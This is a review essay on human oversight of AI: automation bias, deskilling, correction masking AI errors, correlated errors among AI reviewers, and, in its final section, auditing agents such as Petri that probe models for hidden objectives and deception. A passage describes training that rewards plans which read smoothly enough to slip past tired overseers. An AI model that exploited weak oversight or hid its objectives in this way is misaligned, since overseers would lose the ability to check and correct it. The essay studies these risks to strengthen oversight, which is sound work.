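Trainees who saw misleading advice before answering copied it completely 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who answered first. Those who answered first did about as well with misleading advice as trainees who had no AI.

With these figures in the formula, answering first is better unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. The advantage shrinks as the AI improves, from about 8 points when half of the advice is wrong to less than 1 point when a tenth is wrong. The one-point loss when the advice was right could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a larger loss.

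Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), found no such advantage among 70 American doctors who used a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 82% after seeing the AI's, up from 75% before. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first were 8.9 points ahead, a statistically significant difference. These results are compatible with Yan's, because nobody had planted errors in this AI's advice and it scored close to 90% alone, so the doctors had less bad advice to resist.

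Doctors in the trial who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard those answers, but in 48% of the cases sampled, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer who gives an LLM both a paper and a draft review may likewise get their own judgements back and mistake them for confirmation. It is safer to have the AI assess the paper without seeing the review, and to show its assessment to the reviewer only after the reviewer has committed to a view. This takes more of the reviewer's time, but it also keeps the reviewer in practice, which may help prevent long-term loss of skill.

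Warnings about specific pieces of advice may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who again received LLM advice with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the verdicts of three LLMs from other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The researchers had planted the errors, which may have made them easy for other models to spot. If all the models made the same mistake, the advice would still be rated green.

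### How far this applies to reviewers and auditors

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a good AI would give, and no patient's health depended on the answers. They are strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but we can't infer much from them about how often it does so at work. The problem is probably worse in some respects for reviewers and auditors.

Doctors often learn from later tests whether they were right, while reviewers and auditors seldom find out when they have missed something. But even prompt feedback doesn't always stop experts from accepting wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians accept or reject 21 AI recommendations. After each one, the participants learned whether the AI had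 been right and won or lost points. They still rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their licences, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, reviewers who never learn whether the AI was right seem unlikely to do better.

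People also become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Conference reviewers with several papers due in the same week face this kind of competition for their attention.

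Reviewers can check many AI criticisms easily. If the criticism is that a paper lacks a certain comparison, the reviewer can look for it. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when people can check its output this easily. But if the AI finds no serious error in a proof or a set of accounts, the expert has nothing specific to look at and can check the verdict only by redoing the whole assessment. I therefore expect errors of omission to be the greater danger in review and audit, as they were for the breast-screening readers.

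That would favour AI tools that flag more items, though extra flags take time. The screening readers needed a median of 34 seconds for a case with four or more flags, compared with 25 seconds for a case with none.

We can't tell from surveys of reviewers how much of this already happens. Only 13.8% of AAAI-26 committee respondents said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but that doesn't mean most reviewers are hard to sway. Reviewers may give a poor account of their own behaviour, as the pilots who shut down their engines did, and a reviewer who reads the AI review before forming an opinion has no earlier view to change.

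A conference could measure the effect directly with papers that contain a known serious error. Some reviewers would get an AI review that identifies the error, some would get one that misses it, and some would get none. The share of reviewers in each group who report the error would give *r1*, *r0* and the unaided accuracy. AAAI's planted-error test already gives a rough value of *a* for one system, which found 64% of the errors. The trials at AAAI, ICLR and ICML measured none of the other three quantities.

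## How experts lose the skill and attention to check AI

Experiments on automation bias measure how people respond to wrong advice over a few hours. Experts who work with AI for months or years may also get worse at the work itself, because the AI does the tasks that kept them in practice. This is called deskilling, and an expert who has lost the skill to do a task can no longer check how the AI does it.

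### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they keep the operators to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though theirs has faded.

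Watching is also hard because the operator has to judge whether the automatic system is working properly, when the company installed it to do the job better than the operator can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Referees and auditors have more time than plant operators, who may have to act within seconds, but their knowledge can fade in the same way. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results.

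### An accounting firm that forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case close to auditing. The researchers were asking staff at a Northern European accounting firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them. The researchers eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm.

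The task was to track how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. That country's tax and accounting rules give different figures, and accountants have to track the difference over many years. In 2008 the firm adopted software that did this and produced a finished tax report. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but stopped examining them. One pasted the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax agency. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. The firm had appointed one person to keep up with the rules and train the others, and at least one of the others stopped paying attention.

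In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general system that lacked this function, and the appointed expert soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. The accountants had missed an adjustment because they hadn't known that the old software made it. Consultants from the software's maker had to trace the errors. The firm then made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

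The case is good evidence that people can lose a skill without noticing, since neither the accountants nor their managers realised this had happened until the software was gone. It is weaker evidence of how much skill they lost, because nobody tested them before or after, and one case can't show how common the problem is. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the manual work was.

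The harm came from removing software that worked, not from an uncaught mistake. If the software had made mistakes, the tax agency would probably have been the one to find them. A conference that relies on AI reviews has no similar outside body to find mistakes in them.

### Colonoscopies without AI

Medicine provides the best measurements of deskilling. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

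*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

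The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the before and after periods may have differed in other ways. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients. Sánchez adds that the season or a longer-term trend could explain some of the difference. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were so rare that the study could have missed even a fall of almost half.

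Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for a marker on the screen. One way to tell is to take the AI away completely and see whether their performance recovers.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

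| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears some time after the AI is removed. That fits the idea of a habit, but the trial is not a strong test of it. The AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their results are also compatible with a true fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

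In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and can pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

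Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to van de Sande and colleagues, said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. They also warned that if doctors who use AI on some days get worse on days without it, a trial that compares AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate the benefit of AI. According to Budzyń and colleagues, 20 randomised trials had found an average gain of 8.1 points, so a 6-point fall in the comparison group could produce most of a gain that size. Researchers who compare AI reviewers with human reviewers could also overstate the benefit of AI if the humans have grown used to working with it.

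### Why people stop finding rare errors

Experts who keep their skill can still miss errors through inattention. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance research, including work Norman Mackworth published in 1950, that even highly motivated people can't sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial and had to report its rare jumps of two steps at once.

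Reading a paper or a contract is more engaging than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't carry over, but errors are still rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 AI verdicts a day. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, there are five errors a day to find. At 1% there is one every two days, and at 0.1% one every four working weeks. A reviewer who finds nothing for weeks has good reason to start skimming and gets little practice at recognising an error.

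The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* concludes that better AI can weaken oversight, and that capability and "oversight risk" rise together. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as AI improves, but that doesn't mean more errors get through. The share of verdicts that are wrong and uncorrected is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. If the error rate halves from 10% to 5% while the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, uncorrected errors go up from 2% to 2.5%. But if the error rate falls to 1%, uncorrected errors can't exceed 1% even if the reviewer misses every one. A large enough improvement in AI can therefore outweigh a complete loss of attention. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but the reviewer may be there mainly to catch a few very bad ones.

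### What a biologist had to notice

The errors that remain may also be harder to see. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output. When the scientists examined the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average.

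Another kind of error came from differences in how programming languages number items. Python starts at zero and MATLAB at one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher could quickly spot some errors in leg-movement data because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces on a graph should too. Someone who had never worked with flies would not know to look for this. Passi and Singh did not measure skill loss, and these scientists evidently still had their skills, but the cases show what skills they would lose if they stopped doing such analyses themselves.

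Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one geography question.

### How corrections hide a weak AI

When people quietly correct an AI system's output, the final record shows how good the AI and the people are together. It no longer shows how good the AI is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If the AI is right a share *s* of the time and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, the share of correct final results is

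*s* + (1 − *s*)·*c*

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are correct. Anyone who judges the AI by the final results will overestimate its competence by about 35%. The example is theoretical, but the arithmetic applies wherever people correct AI output without keeping the original version.

Masking also hides decline. If reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 67% to 50% lowers the final figure only from 90% to 85%. The final figure would fall by the same 5 points if the AI's accuracy stayed at 67% but reviewers caught only 55% of its errors. An organisation that sees only the final results can't tell whether the AI or its own staff got worse.

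Keeping the AI's original output helps, but a log of corrections contains only the errors that people caught. To estimate the rest, an organisation needs to know what share of errors people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in AI output to see whether people catch them. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and correct 23% of the AI's other outputs, the AI's true error rate is about 23% ÷ 0.70, or 33%. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

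Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted should reduce this problem, since they have less reason to blame the AI for each error.

### From tired reviewers into training

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who supervise AI agents, often by approving one action after another, get less practice at the underlying work and grow tired of approving things. They argue that the damage can then spread to the AI through training.

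Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan if it reads smoothly, while an alert one examines it and might reject it. If developers count careless approvals as successes along with careful ones, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers are then less likely to check the output carefully, which further weakens the feedback.

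Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a tired reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. A good plan is then 75 points more likely to be approved than a bad one when the reviewer is alert, but only 15 points more likely when the reviewer is tired. If polished writing raises a plan's chance of approval by 20 points, polish helps the model's plan get past the tired reviewer more than being right does.

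Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how much of a model's training relies on approvals from tired people. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are increasingly using AI feedback instead. That would weaken this loop but also remove a point at which human judgement could correct the model.

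A developer could test the idea by training one copy of a model on approvals from the start of reviewers' shifts and another on approvals from the end, then having fresh experts compare the results.

### Where new experts will come from

The first people to supervise automation learned the work before it was automated. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. At the accounting firm, for example, two accountants joined around the time the software arrived. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the two never came to know the task as deeply as a colleague who had done it by hand.

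Junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing the simpler parts of a review, which are also the easiest to delegate to AI. Audit firms already use AI to match ledger entries to documents and summarise board minutes, the sort of task trainees have traditionally done. A firm that delegates this work saves money immediately but may not notice a shortage of experienced auditors until its senior staff retire.

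Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe the same risk for surgeons. A trainee who always sees the AI's diagnosis and treatment plan first may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" tests, in which trainees must reach a diagnosis and a plan on their own. Their editorial has no new data on trainees.

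The little data available is more encouraging. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse after it was removed than before they had it, although three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

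These results may not carry over to peer review or auditing. A polyp detector marks a spot, but the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, and so learns a little from each marker. An AI review provides both the criticism and the reasons for it, so a junior reviewer who edits that text misses most of the practice of working them out.

### Whether lost skills matter

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing a truly obsolete skill, such as changing gears by hand, is harmless. If AI becomes better than experts at finding errors, keeping experts in practice might seem a waste of their time, and their corrections could even make the results worse. The World Economic Forum article argues for preserving human skill but also provides evidence for the opposing view. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%, while the leading model went from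 39% in 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026.

But someone has to establish that the AI is better. The science test can show this because specialists wrote the questions and settled the answers. Human experts also decided what was correct in the tests of AI reviewers and of LLMs' legal judgement. Even when a test uses planted errors, an expert has to decide whether each one is a fault worth reporting. Experts also have to repeat this work, because the evidence goes out of date as models and the material they assess change.

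Experts are less necessary where there is another way to check an answer. A computer can check a fully formalised proof line by line, and a company's collapse may expose an error in its accounts. But for questions such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, the judgement of experts in the field is often the only way to check the AI's answer.

Testing an AI reviewer takes far fewer experts than reviewing everything by hand. The 45-scientist study took 469 hours of expert time. A field could therefore let most of its members lose some reviewing skills, as long as enough members regularly review papers without AI. Those reviews would keep the reviewers in practice and provide an independent standard for judging the AI. A conference could assign some papers to such reviewers every year, though it would need a better way to keep AI out than ICML's ban.

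## Why several AI reviewers can fail together

An organisation that doubts its AI reviewer can easily add a second one. AAAI's AI reviews cost under a dollar each, so even five per paper would be far cheaper than one expert. The extra reviews give less protection if the reviewers miss the same faults.

Panels of human reviewers work because people miss different things. A statistician may notice that a sample is too small but overlook a problem with the chemistry, while a chemist may do the opposite. When two reviewers tend to make errors on the same items, their errors are correlated, and the second reviewer catches little that the first missed.

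### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each have a miss rate of *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability *p*². The correlation *ρ* measures how far they depart from this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults:

*ρ* = (P(both miss) − *p*²) ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is the extra chance of a joint miss, and the bottom is the largest value that the extra chance could have. Rearranging gives

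P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, they both miss 4% of faults when their errors are independent and 13.6% when *ρ* is 0.6. An independent second reviewer therefore catches four fifths of what the first one missed, while the correlated one catches about a third. A second reviewer who missed 68% of all faults, but independently of the first, would be as useful as the correlated one.

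For larger panels, a standard formula gives the effective number of reviewers, meaning the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally reliable. If *n* reviewers' errors each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*. Independent reviewers would have a variance of *σ*² ÷ *n*, so

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

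At a correlation of 0.6, three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten to about 1.6. Adding more reviewers can't raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

This formula applies to averages of scores or votes. If the panel instead lists every fault that any member reports, an extra reviewer can't make it miss more faults, though it will add false alarms. Under majority voting, an extra reviewer can make the decision worse, because several weak reviewers with the same blind spot can outvote the one who was right.

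### How similar AI reviews are

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, then compared the results with the conference's own reviews. To measure similarity, they used a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar wording and meaning. They scored the similarity of two reviews as the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

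| Average similarity | ICLR reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The AI reviewers reused many stock questions. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the real reviews sampled. The gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper widened when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard summaries don't explain it.

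The experiment used a single prompt with a fixed format, which makes reviews look more alike. The difference was much smaller among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, where people chose their own models and prompts. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labelled them fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise. The measure also mixes style with substance, so two reviews could list different faults and still score as similar.

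The correlation between GPT-5.1's and Claude's review scores was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. This doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewers share errors, because scores also reflect real quality, and two perfect reviewers would agree completely.

The human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. If AI and human reviewers all measured the same quality, each with their own random noise, the correlation between an AI score and a human one should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The measured correlation was 0.15, which suggests that the AI reviewers agree partly because of something that doesn't affect human reviewers' scores. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 60 papers and GPT-5.1's correlation with the human scores matched the expected 0.26.

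Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predict acceptance, using 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one that Pangram labelled AI-written. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

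The comparison favours the human scores in two ways. Area chairs, like the editors in the cardiology study, see the reviews before they decide, and they may well have given less weight to those that looked machine-written. Papers also typically had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was smaller, with 0.798 for the human scores and 0.751 for the AI scores.

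AI scores can also rise when only the style of a paper changes.

### Repeated criticisms

Comparing individual criticisms avoids the problem of style. In the 45-scientist study, Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

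That sevenfold difference is partly an effect of list length. The AI reviewers averaged about four criticisms and the humans about nine. When every criticism in one list is compared with every criticism in another, two identical lists of four match in 25% of pairs, and two identical lists of nine in only 11%. Relative to those maximums, the AI reviewers still repeated each other roughly three times as much as the humans did.

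In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for the same effect in real conference and journal reviews. An LLM listed the problems each review raised, then grouped those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews didn't get shorter. A third review still added 5.46 problems that the first two hadn't raised, but that was about a tenth fewer than the 6.12 a year earlier.

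LLM use probably explains part of the rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. LLM wording seems to explain little of this gap. When Gusev had an LLM polish or rewrite old human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one point. When Gusev flagged the pre-ChatGPT reviews that scored highest on the detector, they showed no such gap, so the detector probably isn't just picking out people who make common criticisms anyway.

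Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of this rise may come from reviewers who asked an LLM for a paper's weaknesses and wrote them up in their own words, which a detector would miss, but Gusev couldn't tell how much. The exact levels are also uncertain, because LLMs did the sorting and only other LLMs checked the grouping. But the rise looks solid, because three other models repeated the whole procedure on a smaller sample and each found an increase of 8 to 10 points.

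### Whether mixing models from different makers helps

Reviews bought from several AI companies may not be independent, because the companies train their models on much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. A figure above 33% isn't surprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

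*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues worry that as AI mistakes become harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI to find them, while AI systems increasingly share blind spots.

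Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had panels of judge models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known preferred answer.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 | 88.2% |
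| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies made more strongly correlated errors than the three from Google. Adding small open models to the leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, because the two groups make different mistakes. But the most independent panel was less accurate than the three-company panel, because the small models are often wrong.

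The correlation of 0.56 may be too high, because any disagreement with the reference answer counts as an error and some reference answers may be wrong. If 4% were wrong, three judges with otherwise independent errors and 92% measured accuracy would still show a correlation of about 0.4, because all three would be marked wrong on those items. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the answers barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad reference answers affect their correlation much less than they would for more accurate judges. Every study that scores models against an answer key is open to the same doubt to some degree.

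In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the models were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and models from different families were nearly as correlated as models from the same family. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

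For peer review, the most direct evidence comes from the 45-scientist study, which used three AI reviewers, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single AI reviewer missed 64% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. If the three reviewers' misses were independent, all three would miss 26% of these criticisms (0.64³). They actually missed 41%, about what two independent reviewers would miss. Some of these criticisms are probably hard for any other reviewer, human or AI, to think of, so the overlap isn't purely due to faults the AIs share.

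A panel's accuracy also depends on how it combines its members' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A majority vote discards a correct answer given by only a few models, but a person who reads all the answers might recognise it. This is an argument for using several AI reviewers to suggest faults and leaving the verdict to someone else.

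Better design may also make AI reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper. The system scored 0.31 on a measure of review diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and almost zero for models fine-tuned to write reviews. However, *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training on AI-written reviews made the ratings cluster more closely and the reviews more alike. That experiment covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, but public review archives already contain thousands of AI-written reviews that a developer might train on.

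### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

Shared habits could also bias an AI reviewer towards papers that an LLM helped to write. Goel and colleagues found good evidence of a related bias when they had nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. This is to be expected, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake itself. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so choosing a judge from another company, as King and Worthington did, only partly solves the problem.

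The evidence from peer review is weaker. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did on a ten-point scale, and scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points looks like a bonus for LLM-assisted papers.

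When the researchers compared LLM-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, most of the bonus disappeared, leaving about 0.10 points, which could be chance (p = 0.058). Their explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers are more often weak. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest. A small preference for AI-written work could still exist, since there were few LLM-assisted papers and the reviews came from people using 2023 to 2025 models.

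The leniency is itself a problem. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews without a human, it scored almost every paper, good or bad, between 6 and 7. Several reviewers like that would agree closely but provide almost no information about which papers were good.

### How human panels compare

Human panels are an imperfect benchmark. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which covered about 10% of submissions, the two committees disagreed on only 23% of papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. As Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, almost the same result as in a similar 2014 experiment. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted, so the human reviewers did only modestly better than chance.

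People share biases too, and this kind of experiment can't detect them. If both committees undervalue unfashionable topics, they will agree to reject the same good papers. Kohli estimated that ten human judges would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models. But that test used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct, and models that avoided it were marked wrong together.

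Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while AI errors are centralised. This is right in that averaging more reviewers reduces random error but not an error they all share. But a human panel isn't necessarily better, because each reviewer's own error rate also matters. If two reviewers have different miss rates, *p* and *q*, the joint miss rate is *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

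| Pair | Miss rates | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 50% and 50% | 0.1 | 27.5% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20% and 20% | 0.6 | 13.6% |
| One human and one AI reviewer | 50% and 20% | 0.1 | 12.0% |

Here the AI pair does much better than the human pair despite its correlated errors, and replacing one of the AI reviewers with a much less thorough human improves the result further. The low correlation in the last row is plausible because, in the 45-scientist study, an AI and a human reviewer made the same point in 5% of pairs of criticisms, not much more than the 3% for two humans. The benefit of including a human depends on that person forming a view before reading the AI's review.

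Correlated errors do more damage when many institutions use similar models. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a suitable applicant whom the models misjudged would also have been rejected by every firm.

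Researchers currently benefit from some of the noise in human review. If one conference rejects a good paper, they can submit it to another, where different people will read it. But if both conferences rely on similar AI reviewers, the second is likely to repeat the mistake.

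## How AI agents audit AI models

No auditor can see everything an AI model might do, because the model's behaviour depends on what people ask, what instructions it has and which tools it can use. Auditors therefore have to create situations and watch what happens. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives. In practice, these audits also look for other bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm.

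The worst behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, an auditor who reads 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and one who reads 2,300 has about a 90% chance. Anthropic runs 2,300 test sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its method. At ten minutes per session, one person would need almost ten working weeks to read them all, about as long as the gap between Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 in autumn 2026.

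Developers therefore use auditing agents, AI systems that plan and run tests on another AI model and report what they find.

### One run of Petri

Petri is an auditing agent that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. In one of its first uses, Anthropic studied whether models would report an organisation's wrongdoing without anyone asking them to. A run has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the situation to test.
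2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It tells the model under test (the target) that it works for a fictional organisation, gives it a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hides evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files.
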